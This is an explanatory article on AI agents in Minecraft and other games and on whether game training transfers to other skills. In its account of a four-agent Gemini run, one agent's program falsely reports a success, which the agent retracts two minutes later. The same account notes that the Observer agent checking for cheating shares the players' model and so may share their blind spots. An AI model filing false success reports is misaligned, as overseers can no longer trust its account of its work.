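Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built *Voyager* without training a model. They connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to Mineflayer, an open-source JavaScript library for Minecraft bots. A program written with Mineflayer can read the player's position, inventory and surroundings as text and carry out actions such as mining a block or crafting an item. The version of GPT-4 they used couldn't process images, so Voyager relied on this text instead of images of the game.

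Voyager runs in a loop. GPT-4 receives a description of the player's situation and lists of completed and failed tasks, and proposes a new task that should be neither too easy nor too hard. GPT-4 then writes a program for the task. Mineflayer runs the program and returns any errors, or messages such as that the player needs two more planks. GPT-4 revises the program and tries again. GPT-4, prompted separately, checks whether the task is done. If it is, the program goes into a skill library, where later programs can use it. After four failed rounds, Voyager moves on to another task.

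In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager collected 63 different kinds of item, 3.3 times as many as earlier language-model methods. It made iron tools in all three of its runs and diamond tools in one. Its underlying model, GPT-4, also made mistakes, such as proposing to craft a copper sword, which the game didn't have, and repeatedly trying to burn cobblestone as fuel.

The researchers then put Voyager in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four new tasks, such as making a compass. With its skill library, it succeeded in all 12 attempts and needed 18 to 21 rounds on average. Without the library, it still succeeded in 11 of the 12, but took 26 to 36 rounds. The library therefore mainly saved Voyager time, but it helped AutoGPT, a weaker agent that also used GPT-4, succeed in four of 12 attempts instead of none.

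What Voyager learned in Minecraft helped somewhat, but its language model mattered much more. Voyager obtained 5.7 times as many kinds of item when GPT-4 wrote its programs as when GPT-3.5 did, with the rest of the system unchanged. Neither model had extra practice at Minecraft, but GPT-4 was much better at writing code.

### Four Gemini agents and a dragon

The October 2026 run by Faldor and colleagues also used Mineflayer, but with much less scaffolding than Voyager. Four copies of a general coding agent, each running Google's Gemini 4 Argon model on its own cloud machine, started without a skill library or a system for choosing tasks. They had their usual software tools and one paragraph about the goal, which was to kill the Ender Dragon by any means that survival mode allows. Their general instructions, the same as for any other environment, were to check the results of their actions,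 build reusable tools, keep notes in a shared memory and report honestly.

The dragon died 27 hours and 14 minutes after the first program ran. By then the agents had written 2,783 programs, exchanged 229 chat messages and died 605 times. The median program ran for 33.5 seconds, and 22% of programs ended in an error.

Ten minutes in, an agent called janesick proposed a division of labour, and within a minute another agent, auratian, suggested a different one. The team soon decided that gyldenia would find food and beds, bulicame would mine diamonds, janesick would make tools and auratian would prepare a portal to the Nether. The portal was working after an hour and 42 minutes.

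To reach the dragon, players need twelve Eyes of Ender, each made from blaze powder, which comes from the Nether, and a pearl from a monster called an Enderman. An Enderman attacks anyone who looks at it, but it is nearly three blocks tall, so three of the agents built shelters with ceilings two blocks high and could fight it from inside, where it couldn't reach them. They had 15 pearls after five and a half hours. The agents had more trouble with the blaze powder, taking more than six hours to bring any home, and at one point one agent, janesick, burned to death carrying twelve portions of it.

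An Eye of Ender flies towards the nearest stronghold, an underground structure that contains the portal to the dragon. Janesick threw two eyes from different places, recorded each one's direction and calculated where the lines crossed. That point was 1.3 km from the team's village and only 43 m from the portal room. On the way there, auratian drowned and dropped all twelve eyes. Dropped items eventually vanish, so two agents sent bulicame the exact location and the deadline, and bulicame recovered the eyes with two and a half minutes left.

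The shared notes helped the team stop repeating mistakes. Nineteen minutes into the run, gyldenia warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting command, and code with the fix later appeared in 655 programs by all four agents. The agents also corrected false reports. When one of auratian's programs reported a success that hadn't happened, auratian retracted it two minutes later. This was learning of a sort, but it took place in notes and code, and the run didn't change the model's weights.

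The dragon took up nearly 14 of the 27 hours and killed the agents 69 times. About 21 hours into the run, auratian pointed out that ten crystals on tall obsidian pillars kept restoring the dragon to full health. It also worked out that the agents could reach the crystals without a pickaxe by stacking dirt to climb up beside each pillar, then punch the crystal and dig back down by hand. The team destroyed all ten over the next four hours and 40 minutes. The dragon died 39 minutes later, when bulicame had 2.5 of its 20 health points left.

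Standard advice for human players is to destroy the crystals first. Gemini 4 Argon had presumably seen this advice in training, yet the agents fought the dragon for more than seven hours before acting on it. Knowing a fact about Minecraft evidently didn't guarantee that they would use it when needed.

A fifth agent, the Observer, watched the run without playing, checked the players' claims against the server's records, and found no cheating. But it was another copy of Gemini 4 Argon, so it might share the players' blind spots. The stronger evidence is that the server's log recorded the win and none of the 2,783 programs used a server command. The researchers also reviewed a sample of the logs.

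The win cost $520 and would have cost $1,040 at the standard list price. Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* gives $810 and $1,620, but those figures also cover the Observer and another day of activity after the win.

### How much the win shows

Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that they describe a single run, so nobody knows how often the same team would succeed. This was the first run they launched, so they didn't pick the best of many. But even a team that wins only one game in ten would have a 10% chance of winning its first.

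The game was also on Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage and hunger can't kill a player. Mineflayer let the agents see through rock and planned their routes. The agents already knew Minecraft, so the run doesn't show that they could master an unfamiliar game. They were slow by expert standards, since the human speedrun record for a random world is under seven minutes. Ordinary players, however, take a median of 45 hours to finish the game.

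Two community projects had already reported AI agents killing the dragon, and Faldor and colleagues claim only the first win with standard Mineflayer, no specially chosen world and no other game-specific tools written by people. In September 2026, a project called AI Bengineering had a single Claude Opus 5 agent win on Normal difficulty, which is harder than Easy. That agent had 37 ready-made tools for high-level actions. It took less than four hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*. The other project, by a developer named Malde, combined a planning model with a second model that chose actions. It played on Peaceful difficulty, which removes nearly all hostile monsters, in a fixed world known from speedruns.

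The single Claude agent won much faster, and on a harder setting, which suggests that good tools can save a lot of time. But the two runs also used different models and different worlds, so the comparison doesn't prove this.

General models do much worse when they have to play from images. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory for Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested single agents that saw the game and received some information in text, and divided the route to the dragon into 24 milestones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached an average of 6.3 milestones. With a memory system that stored past images, notes and reusable procedures, it reached 16, but it never killed the dragon.

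This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the interface, because the agents in that study also played alone, had a limit of 36,000 steps, and lost all their items and everything they had built whenever they died. The Gemini agents usually came back to a world that still had their chests, portals and teammates. Even so, knowing the recipe for an iron pickaxe wasn't enough, since GPT-6 Astra surely knew it as well as Gemini 4 Argon did.

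### Is Minecraft where the ability came from?

The earlier agents learned Minecraft by training on it, while the 2026 agents were general coding agents with a Minecraft library.

| System | Seeing and moving | Deciding what to do next |
|---|---|---|
| VPT | Learned from video, then from play | Rewards that people chose for each item |
| DreamerV3 | Learned from play, with simplified controls | Rewards that people chose for each item |
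| Dreamer 4 | Learned from recordings | Prompts that people put in order |
| Voyager | Mineflayer | GPT-4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon team | Mineflayer | Gemini 4 Argon |

VPT and the Dreamer agents learned to control a player while people decided the order of the steps. In Voyager and the Gemini run, the model decided the order, and Mineflayer, a library written by people, handled the controls. The dragon run therefore didn't complete VPT's work on learning the controls. Engadget concludes that general agents can now beat complex games that used to require custom AI software. That is a fair description of the planning, but Mineflayer is also custom software, and it handled the controls that the earlier agents had spent years of game time learning to use.

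The agents that got furthest in Minecraft had learned to plan and program before they played it, and they were not the ones with the most Minecraft training. Voyager fits this pattern, since replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 improved its play enormously with no extra practice. If playing games produced general ability, one might expect the agents with the most Minecraft training to get furthest, so these results suggest that agents bring general ability to the game more than they gain it there.

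There are two reasons to be careful with this argument. First, some of what looks like general ability may be remembered advice about Minecraft. Testing the agents on a game that nobody had written about would distinguish between them. Second, Faldor and colleagues say their agents were not built for Minecraft, but Gemini 4 Argon's training may still have included other games, which might have contributed to the ability.

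The argument also applies much better to planning than to control. Most agents that play from the screen, including SIMA 2, Google DeepMind's agent for many different 3D games, have needed training on games. Dreamer 4 provides the most direct comparison between training on Minecraft and general training. Even before it practised in its world model, the version that had learned to predict video from a few thousand hours of Minecraft imitated the contractors better than Gemma 3 did, although Gemma 3 had trained on far more data with far more computing power.

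## Do skills carry over to games an agent has never seen?

Some skills carry over. Agents trained on many games can often walk around, fight and use menus in an unfamiliar one. With the same amount of practice in the new game, they do better than agents with no earlier training. But they still fail at many tasks, and their earlier training helps least with what is specific to that game.

Most of the evidence comes from three agents that play from the screen: Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, ByteDance's Game-TARS, and NitroGen, built by researchers at NVIDIA and several universities. They test skill transfer better than the Minecraft agents that used Mineflayer, because they have to work the controls as well as decide what to do.

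### How researchers test an agent on a new game

Tests of whether skills carry over vary in difficulty, depending on what researchers leave out of training. A new map usually changes only the layout, as Luo and colleagues point out, while a new mode of the same game can change the opponents, rewards or rules. Leaving out a whole game makes the test harder, though an agent can still do well using only skills it learned in training.

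Tests also differ in how much help the agent gets. In a zero-shot test, it gets no training in the new game. Other tests allow fine-tuning, or further training on the new game. In 2022, for example, researchers trained one agent on 41 Atari games and then fine-tuned it on five others. An agent called REGENT keeps its weights fixed but looks up examples in recorded demonstrations of the new game. Researchers describe all of these as tests on unseen games, but only the zero-shot agent has had no earlier exposure to the game.

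Which agent plays better can also depend on whether the game pauses while the agent thinks, which has nothing to do with how unfamiliar the game is. Luo and colleagues report that, on four public benchmarks with pausing, OpenAI's general model GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 52.1 and a small version of Gamer, the game-trained model described earlier, averaged 33.9. When the games kept running, GPT-5.6 Sol's average fell to 17.6 and Gamer's to 29.5.

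### How SIMA 2 works

SIMA 1, from 2024, could follow hundreds of short instructions, such as "Go to the campfire", in a range of 3D games. It started with image-recognition networks that were already trained, but it learned language only from the notes attached to its gameplay recordings. It couldn't understand words that didn't appear in those notes, and it couldn't reply or reason in words.

Its successor, described in *SIMA 2* (2025), is a Gemini Flash-Lite model, one of the smaller and faster models in Google's Gemini family. SIMA 2 receives screen images and an instruction, and writes text. Some of that text is reasoning or conversation, and the rest follows a fixed format that a program converts into key presses, mouse clicks and mouse movements. The agent gets no hidden information about the state of the game.

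Most of its training data came from people playing ten environments: three research worlds and seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky, Valheim and Goat Simulator 3. Some players described their actions afterwards. Others worked in pairs, with one person giving instructions and the other carrying them out. The pairs' recordings are better for teaching an agent to follow instructions, because the instructions caused the actions.

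Recordings of play don't include the player's reasoning, so the researchers picked a fairly small number of good recordings and had a larger model, Gemini Pro, write reasoning and dialogue to fit the actions. This synthetic data teaches the agent to connect its reasoning with its actions, although the reasoning is only Gemini's guess at what the players were thinking. The researchers also mixed in ordinary Gemini training data to preserve the model's general abilities, but its scores on coding, maths and science tests still fell.

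The last stage was RL on tasks that each had a saved game situation, an instruction and a function that checked whether the agent had succeeded. People suggested many of the tasks after exploring a randomly chosen situation, and the researchers removed any that a person couldn't finish in time. All the RL took place in the ten training environments.

### SIMA 2 in games it had practised

The researchers first tested SIMA 2 in those ten environments, starting from saved situations that were not in its training data. In the research worlds, a program could check the state of the game directly. Commercial games rarely allow this, so programs checked for on-screen text that indicated the result. When no program could judge a task, five people judged each attempt from a video.

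SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and came close to people who had experience with the games. But those people had the same time limits as the agents, sometimes as short as three seconds, and they did better without them. SIMA 2 was also clearly behind people in gathering resources and combat. To hunt a deer in Valheim, for example, the player usually has to crouch, approach from downwind and strike quickly, or else chase the deer.

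### SIMA 2 in two games it had not

For the harder test, the researchers kept two games, ASKA and Minecraft, out of SIMA 2's game training. ASKA is a survival game about building a Viking village. In Minecraft, they used 50 kinds of task from the suite by Fan and colleagues, with 15 starting situations for each.

The two games test slightly different things. ASKA has been available only since June 2024, so Gemini's training data probably contained little about it. Minecraft is discussed all over the internet, so Gemini had already learned what coal and zombies were, and playing the game was the only new part.

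SIMA 1 could do little in either game. In ASKA it could do things like open the map or pick up an object right beside it, and in Minecraft it completed only two kinds of task, digging up dirt and killing a spider. SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of the 50 Minecraft categories, such as collecting logs and coal and fighting skeletons. Its success rate was over 10% (presumably percentage points) higher than SIMA 1's in each game.

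The figure of 26 out of 50 measures the breadth of SIMA 2's skills, but it's easy to mistake for a success rate. If a category counts with just one success in 15 attempts, SIMA 2 could have succeeded in anywhere from 3.5% to 52% of its attempts.

The researchers also recruited people who had played other video games but never ASKA or Minecraft, and gave them written instructions on the controls and basic mechanics. On their first attempts, these players succeeded about 32% of the time on 25 ASKA tasks and 19% of the time on 16 Minecraft tasks. The researchers conclude that SIMA 2's initial ability is approaching that of a person new to the game.

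The researchers also caution against reading too much into the comparison, because people's failures more often came from running out of time and agents' from exploring badly. They counted only first attempts because a person picks up the basics within two or three tasks. SIMA 2's weights don't change as it attempts tasks unless researchers train it further, as they did in a separate self-improvement experiment in ASKA, so a beginner who matches it on the first task could be well ahead by the fourth.

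Two more demonstrations used less familiar settings. In The Gunk, an adventure game about cleaning up a planet with a suction tool, SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes with a person telling it what to do at each stage. It had never used such a tool, but it inferred from the on-screen words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" that it should hold down the left mouse button. It also found its way around photorealistic scenes generated by Genie 3. These examples are encouraging, but the researchers did not measure how often SIMA 2 succeeded in The Gunk.

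In *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, called SIMA 2 an interesting result. He said that earlier attempts to train one system to play many games had not succeeded, and that playing in real time from images alone is "hard mode".

### What Gemini could do without the game training

To test whether Gemini could already play these games, the researchers gave ordinary Gemini models the automatically checked tasks in the ten training environments. Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded 3.2% of the time and the larger Gemini Pro 7.0%, even after considerable work on the prompts to get usable commands from them.

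These models could describe a scene and explain how to chop down a tree, but they could hardly ever chop one down. Training on text and images evidently had not taught them low-level control, and using a larger model helped only a little. This may be less true of newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored much better in paused games, which suggests that some general models can now play reasonably well when they have time to think, and that a large part of their remaining difficulty is acting quickly enough.

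The 3.2% and 7.0% are also scores from games that SIMA 2 had practised, so they show only that training on a game helps an agent play that game. The researchers did not report how ordinary Gemini did in ASKA or Minecraft, so we can't tell how much of SIMA 2's success there came from practising other games.

### NitroGen and the 52% improvement

NitroGen comes closer to answering that question because it doesn't use language. Its 40,000 hours of training video come from players who show an on-screen picture of their gamepad that lights up each button they press. A program identifies the presses with 96% accuracy, then covers the picture so that the agent can't read them from it. The agent predicts the next 16 gamepad actions from a single small image of the game. It can't follow instructions or plan ahead, so any skill it carries over to a new game must come from recognising situations and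 reacting to them.

For each of two games, the researchers trained NitroGen on everything except that game and then fine-tuned it on a limited amount of play from it. For comparison, they trained an identical network from scratch on the same recordings of the game, with the same computing budget. The earlier training raised the rate of completed tasks by an average of 10% in a dungeon game seen from above and 25% in a 3D action role-playing game.

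With 30 hours of recordings from the role-playing game, the gain was 52% for combat, 25% for navigation and 5% for tasks specific to that game. We would expect this pattern if agents carry over what games have in common. Action role-playing games also make up 35% of NitroGen's training video, more than any other genre, so the training data included more games similar to the role-playing game than to the dungeon game.

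All these gains are relative:

relative gain = (new success rate − old success rate) ÷ old success rate

The abstract of *NitroGen* reports a relative gain of "up to 52%", which shows that earlier training helped but not whether the agent is any good at the new game. If an agent trained from scratch wins 50% of its fights and one with earlier training wins 76%, the relative gain is 26 ÷ 50, or 52%. The relative gain is also 52% if the win rates are 5% and 7.6%, but the second agent then still loses about 12 fights out of 13. A small relative gain can mislead too, because an agent that already succeeds 80% of the time can't improve by more than 25%, however much it has learned.

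It also isn't a zero-shot result. Someone who had studied 30 hours of recordings would hardly call the game new.

### Game-TARS and the keyboard

*Game-TARS* (2025) describes an agent that acts only by moving the mouse, clicking it or pressing keys. Every computer game accepts key presses, while commands designed for one game, such as "craft a pickaxe", are useless in most others. Using these common controls allowed the researchers to combine over 20,000 hours of play from about 500 games with recordings of agents writing code and using websites, and with ordinary image and text data.

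A shared set of keys causes a problem, because the same key can do different things in different games. The researchers therefore reassigned keys at random during part of the training. If the instructions said that X meant "forward", the agent had to press X instead of W, the usual key. They also varied the mouse's sensitivity, which the agent had to work out from the effects of its first movements.

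Another problem was that an agent could predict most actions correctly by copying the last one, because players do the same thing as a moment earlier more than 90% of the time. The researchers halved the weight of an action each time it was repeated. Overall prediction accuracy fell from 59% to 47%, but accuracy on the moments when the action changed rose from 12% to 39%, and the agent succeeded more often in play.

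In Minecraft, the Game-TARS agent completed 72.0% of tasks that involved moving around and handling objects, 55.4% of crafting and menu tasks, and 66.1% of combat tasks. The best earlier agents in the comparison completed 42.1%, 36.7% and 31.9%. But the training data included a lot of Minecraft, so these were new tasks in a familiar game.

The more relevant result is that success in Minecraft rose from 42% to 65% when the researchers added data from other games, and to 72% when they also added data that didn't come from games. Training on other games seems to have helped, but it also added 200 billion tokens (small units of text or image data), so the agent trained for much longer. Adding the same amount of non-game data instead would have shown how much of the improvement depended on games.

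The researchers tested Game-TARS on four browser games that were new to it and found that it was close to first-time human players or better in most of them. It beat them in a jumping game and a flying game. The games paused while the agent was thinking, and the comparison used its best score from at least five runs against the best score among at least four people. Using the best score makes an unreliable player look good. For example, an agent with a 20% chance of playing well in each run has a 67% chance of at least one good run in five.

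Game-TARS also outscored GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on nearly every map of ViZDoom, a research version of the shooter Doom. It had not trained on ViZDoom, yet the researchers saw it peek around corners and dodge projectiles. Its skills did carry over to a new game, but because it had trained on other shooters, this was not carry-over to a new kind of game.

### What researchers found in 2026

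In a newer study, summarised by Luo and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues continued a model's pretraining on games in 120 configurations, varying the amount of data, the variety of game worlds and the size of the model. More data improved performance in the worlds the model had trained on. More variety helped in related worlds, but only a little in distant ones. Early in training, the model seemed to learn mainly how to use the controls, which helped almost everywhere. Later it learned more about particular worlds, which helped only in those worlds and similar ones.

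Other researchers have used software to produce the practice games. For Game2Player, an AI agent adapted web games into 568 environments with 3,436 tasks, and other agents played them. Training on 307 hours of this play raised a model's average progress from 30.0% to 53.1% on GameWorld, a collection of browser games that were not in the training set.

*Player-1* (2026) presents a model that trained on 6,044 recordings of play and then practised in 16 synthetic environments. Luo and colleagues report that it succeeded at 38.33% of tasks in a Minecraft test, compared with 12.63% for the strongest rival. The rivals were different models, so the comparison is weaker evidence of how much the synthetic games contributed.

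A study of browser games by Yi and colleagues, also in the survey, used only two or three training games. A small model learned from hand-written programs that played those games, then attempted two new games without further training. On the first task, it succeeded in 26 of 30 runs in one game and 24 of 30 in the other, compared with at most 19 and 12 for other methods. Every method scored zero on the second task because the target was too far away to reach within the 100 steps allowed, so partial progress was more informative. By that measure, the model got much further than the best alternative in one game (39.4% against 24.3%) and slightly less far in the other (58.0% against 59.6%).

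Some researchers now test under stricter conditions. In *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026), a small model practises on 395 browser games and is then tested on separate GameWorld tasks, in games that keep running while it decides what to do.

Training on many games may mainly prepare a model to learn the next one. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) gives evidence of this for world models, though not for agents. Researchers trained models on 2 to 20 games and tested them on five others. Before any training on the new games, no model predicted more than 3% of their frames exactly. After training on 1,000 steps of human play from the new games, the model first trained on 2 games predicted 26.8% exactly, and the one first trained on 20 predicted 35.3%.

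The variety of games also mattered more than the amount of data. With similar amounts of data, a model trained on 20 games reached 34.0%, compared with 29.2% for one trained on four. The researchers trained each model only once and developed part of their method while looking at the five test games, so the exact figures may differ elsewhere.

### What comes from the games and what from the underlying model

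An agent like SIMA 2 gets its skill from two sources, its foundation model and its practice in games. Separating their effects requires a comparison in which only one of them changes.

| Comparison | What changes | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| SIMA 2 and ordinary Gemini, in the training games | Game training | How much practice helps in the games practised |
| NitroGen and the same network from scratch, in a held-out game | Earlier training on other games | How much other games help after some practice in the new one |
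| Game2Player's model before and after training, on GameWorld | Game training | How much it helps in separate browser games |
| SIMA 1 and SIMA 2, in ASKA and Minecraft | Foundation model, game data and RL | That the whole system improved, but not which part was responsible |
| Voyager with GPT-3.5 and with GPT-4, in Minecraft | Foundation model | How much a better model helps when software handles the controls |

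NitroGen and Game2Player provide the best evidence that game training itself carries over. Both improved in games outside their main training set, and NitroGen did so without any knowledge from text. These gains came in games of a familiar kind, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that the benefits shrink as games become less like those used in training.

The foundation model's contribution is clearest in Voyager's switch from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. For agents that play from the screen, the evidence is less direct. SIMA 2 could follow instructions in French or emojis although its game training was entirely in English, so that ability can only have come from Gemini. Its ability to read "HOLD" in The Gunk and its knowledge of what a Minecraft zombie is probably came from Gemini too. But to measure how much Gemini's pretraining adds to success in a new game, researchers would have to give identical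 game training to two networks, one with that pretraining and one without. SIMA 1 comes closest to the second network, but it also lacked SIMA 2's synthetic reasoning data and one of its training games.

The two sources probably also matter to different degrees in different games. Game-TARS compares an agent that reasoned in words at selected moments with one that never did. Reasoning raised the score in the number puzzle 2048 from 445 to 924 but lowered it in Doom from 13.2 to 11.5. Quick reactions learned in other shooters help an agent in a new shooter, but they are of little use in a new puzzle game, where the agent has to work out the rules. Critics say that current models still fail at this.

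## Does training on games improve anything besides play?

Training on games sometimes improves other skills. Small language models have scored higher on tests of maths and visual reasoning after training on games as simple as Snake. But SIMA 2, which trained on much richer games, was worse at maths, science and coding than the Gemini model it started from. Training on game recordings has also helped robots, though mostly simulated ones.

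### Learning geometry from Snake

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that takes in text and images, on two simple tasks. In Snake, the model saw a ten-by-ten board with two snakes and picked the best and worst next moves. In Rotation, it saw two pictures of a 3D object and judged whether the object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. It reasoned in words before answering. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and correct formatting earned another 0.1. The researchers generated 36,000 separate examples of each task, so the training was more like answering questions about a game than playing it from start to finish.

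They then tested the model on questions that had nothing to do with either game.

| Test | Before game training | After Snake and Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Maths questions with pictures | 47.7 | 50.6 |
| Geometry | 44.8 | 57.1 |
| Arithmetic about scenes of 3D blocks | 54.9 | 81.7 |
| University-level questions in many subjects | 45.7 | 47.7 |

The largest gains came on questions about space, which both tasks train. Snake helped more with coordinates, while Rotation helped more with angles and lengths. The model's average score on general vision tests barely changed.

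The gain in maths is small, and much of it may come from the instructions rather than the game. The Snake prompts included reasoning tips written by GPT-4o, such as working out how many squares away the nearest apple was. A model trained on Snake with these tips scored 49.4 in maths. A model trained without them scored 48.0, only 0.3 more than before training. The tips mattered much less for the block scenes, where the scores were 82.6 with them and 80.4 without.

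Xie and colleagues also report that their model did better than models trained on maths. It averaged 57.1 on two geometry tests, compared with 28.4 for MM-Eureka, which other researchers had built by training the same base model on maths problems. But MM-Eureka did slightly better on one of the tests, with 53.1 against 51.0, and its average was low because it scored 3.8 on the other. The base model had scored 45.6 on that second test, so MM-Eureka may have had trouble with the answer format. On the maths tests the two models were almost level, at 50.6 and 50.1.

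The results on the block scenes don't show a special benefit of games either, since six models trained on other reasoning data scored between 65 and 83, compared with 54.9 for the base model. Still, it is impressive that training on Snake, whose data is free to generate, worked about as well as training on collections of maths problems.

### Self-play with three cards

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, had language models play whole games against themselves. They used tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which has only three cards. As with AlphaZero, one network played both sides, and its reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Because one side often has an advantage, training compared each result with the average for that side:

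advantage = result − average result for that side in that game

The correction subtracts each player's average score from their result. If the player who moves first averages 0.4 and the other player −0.4, a win counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the models ended up writing down moves with almost no reasoning, down from about 2,000 characters, and their average on reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

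With the correction, all five models improved on a set of eight tests, mostly in maths and science.

| Model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 44.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 49.6 | 10.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 33.8 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.9 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 61.8 | 1.4 |

The three models with large gains are base models, which have learned to predict text but have had little or no training in answering questions. The other two had already had that training and gained much less. This suggests that the games mainly taught the base models to think a problem through and give a clear answer, which ordinary training would also have taught them. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the smallest model's score to 43.4, almost as high as training on all three games. Kuhn poker has only three cards and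 can't contain much mathematics, but it could easily teach a model to consider each case in turn.

Liu and colleagues favour the explanation that reasoning habits carried over from the games to maths. They used GPT-4.1 to label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 maths solutions. Late in training, the models worked case by case in 72% of games and 71% of maths solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of maths solutions, presumably because fewer maths problems need it. These figures are consistent with the explanation, but they don't prove that the habits caused the higher scores.

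The choice of opponent mattered too. A model that always played against one of Google's Gemini models raised its win rate from zero to 62.5%, but improved less on the reasoning tests than a model trained by self-play. Training the smallest model to copy 25,000 games played by a larger model raised its average to 39.7, about half the gain from self-play.

### Why random rewards can raise maths scores

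Researchers usually train models on maths by giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Shao and colleagues first showed in 2025 that some models improve substantially even when the rewards are random or favour wrong answers. If a model can do better on a maths test without learning any maths from the reward, a higher maths score after training on a game such as Snake may have little to do with the game.

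In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) investigated how this happens. They rewarded each answer at random, with a 50% chance. Scores on MATH-500, a popular set of 500 maths problems, rose noticeably for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not for a Llama model.

Wu and colleagues found two reasons for the apparent gain. First, the Qwen base models did much worse when questions came in the official chat format, so part of the gain came from getting used to that format. Second, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had evidently seen many of the MATH-500 problems before. Given only the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, and its continuation contained the right answer 53.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for the Llama model. On a newer set of problems, the Qwen model could not complete a single question. They conclude that random rewards led it to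 recall the MATH-500 answers.

They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have trained on. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers made the model worse quickly.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) examines the effect of random rewards when training uses clipping, a common limit on how far one training step can change a model. Such training mainly changes how varied the model's answers are, and the model doesn't learn from the content of the rewards. A higher score alone therefore doesn't show that the model learned anything from the reward. The researchers believe their training problems don't overlap with the Qwen model's training data, and they don't regard random rewards as a substitute for real ones.

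The most direct control is to repeat the game training with the same prompts and number of training steps, but with random rewards. Xie and colleagues did this for Snake by choosing the "best" and "worst" moves at random. The model then averaged 49.4 over maths, geometry and block scenes, compared with 49.1 before training and 62.3 after training with the right moves. (The three scores they list for random moves average 50.1, which is still close to no gain.) So in this experiment, the model had to learn something about Snake to improve.

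This doesn't settle whether the model needed a game. Learning to sort lists might have trained it to work just as carefully and persistently. To test that, researchers would need a second control that gives the model the same amount of training, with correct rewards, on a task that isn't a game.

The closest Liu and colleagues came to testing random rewards was training against an opponent that moved at random, and training collapsed instead of improving the model. But those rewards weren't random, because a model that plays well still beats a random opponent more often than one that plays badly. The 8-point gain by Octothinker, a Llama model with extra maths training, is better evidence against the memory explanation. Wu and colleagues recommend testing several families of models on problems that cannot have been in their training data, and experiments with games need both precautions.

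### How broad does the practice have to be?

*Gym-V* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents 179 visual puzzles and games in which programs generate the tasks and check the answers. The team trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one category each, then tested every copy on unseen puzzles from all six categories. They conclude that varied training improves performance on many kinds of puzzle, while narrow training can make it worse on some.

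Their main example of varied training is weaker than it looks. They rank the categories by the total improvement each one produced, and "cognition", which includes mental rotation and completing visual patterns, comes first with 33.1 points. But half of that total is improvement on cognition puzzles. The order changes if each category is scored only on the improvement it produced in the other five.

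| Category used for training | Kinds of puzzle in training | Average change in the other five categories |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 19 | +5.6 points |
| Graphs | 21 | +4.7 |
| Puzzles | 21 | +4.3 |
| Logic | 15 | +3.6 |
| Cognition | 8 | +3.3 |
| Geometry | 6 | +1.1 |

The researchers' general conclusion is still fairly well supported, since training on categories with more kinds of puzzle transferred better. Geometry training lowered scores in three other categories, by as much as 3.4 points in puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. Meng and colleagues suggest that many geometry tasks require a single measurement, so the model learned to read off answers to problems it should have worked through step by step.

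Some of the gains may have little to do with the skills in each category. Scores on logic puzzles rose by 6 to 10 points whichever category the model trained on, and training on logic did not produce the largest gain. Gains this similar could come from something all the training had in common, such as learning to answer in the expected form. The random-reward control would help test this too.

Meng and colleagues also trained models on games that take many turns, and they describe the transfer between these games as fragile. Yet scores rose in 11 of the 12 cases where a model trained on one game and played another. The large gains were all in FrozenLake, where the player crosses a grid without falling through holes in the ice. Training on Minesweeper raised the FrozenLake score from 0.3 to 45.3 out of 100. In the other games the gains were under 10 points. The only loss was in the number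 puzzle 2048, where training on FrozenLake lowered the score from 0.2 to −2.5. The researchers think the model had learned cautious, local moves that don't suit a game in which every move shifts the whole board.

*Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for an agent that uses language to work out a game's rules and plan with them. After training on Minesweeper, the agent kept improving as it played FrozenLake, and vice versa, even though its weights didn't change in the new game. Reasoning about rules may carry over better than habits of play. But both games are puzzles on small grids, much more similar to each other than to a maths exam.

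### What SIMA 2 lost

SIMA 2 provides the clearest evidence that training on games can make a model worse at other tasks. Google DeepMind compared it with the same Gemini model without the game training, and *SIMA 2* reports the changes as percentages of the original model's score.

| Test | After imitation of recorded play | After RL as well |
|---|---|---|
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
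| Competition maths (AIME) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

The researchers describe these losses as "modest" and "minor" but don't give the original scores, so it is hard to know how much the losses matter in practice. If Gemini had answered 80% of the science questions correctly, SIMA 2 would have answered about 64% correctly. Most people would call that a serious loss in a general assistant, though it may be worth accepting to get an agent that plays games.

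The word "modest" makes more sense when SIMA 2 is compared with other agents. The researchers cite work in which training a model only on actions destroyed its ability to hold a conversation. SIMA 2 can still converse, but it lost ground on these tests even though its training included ordinary Gemini data.

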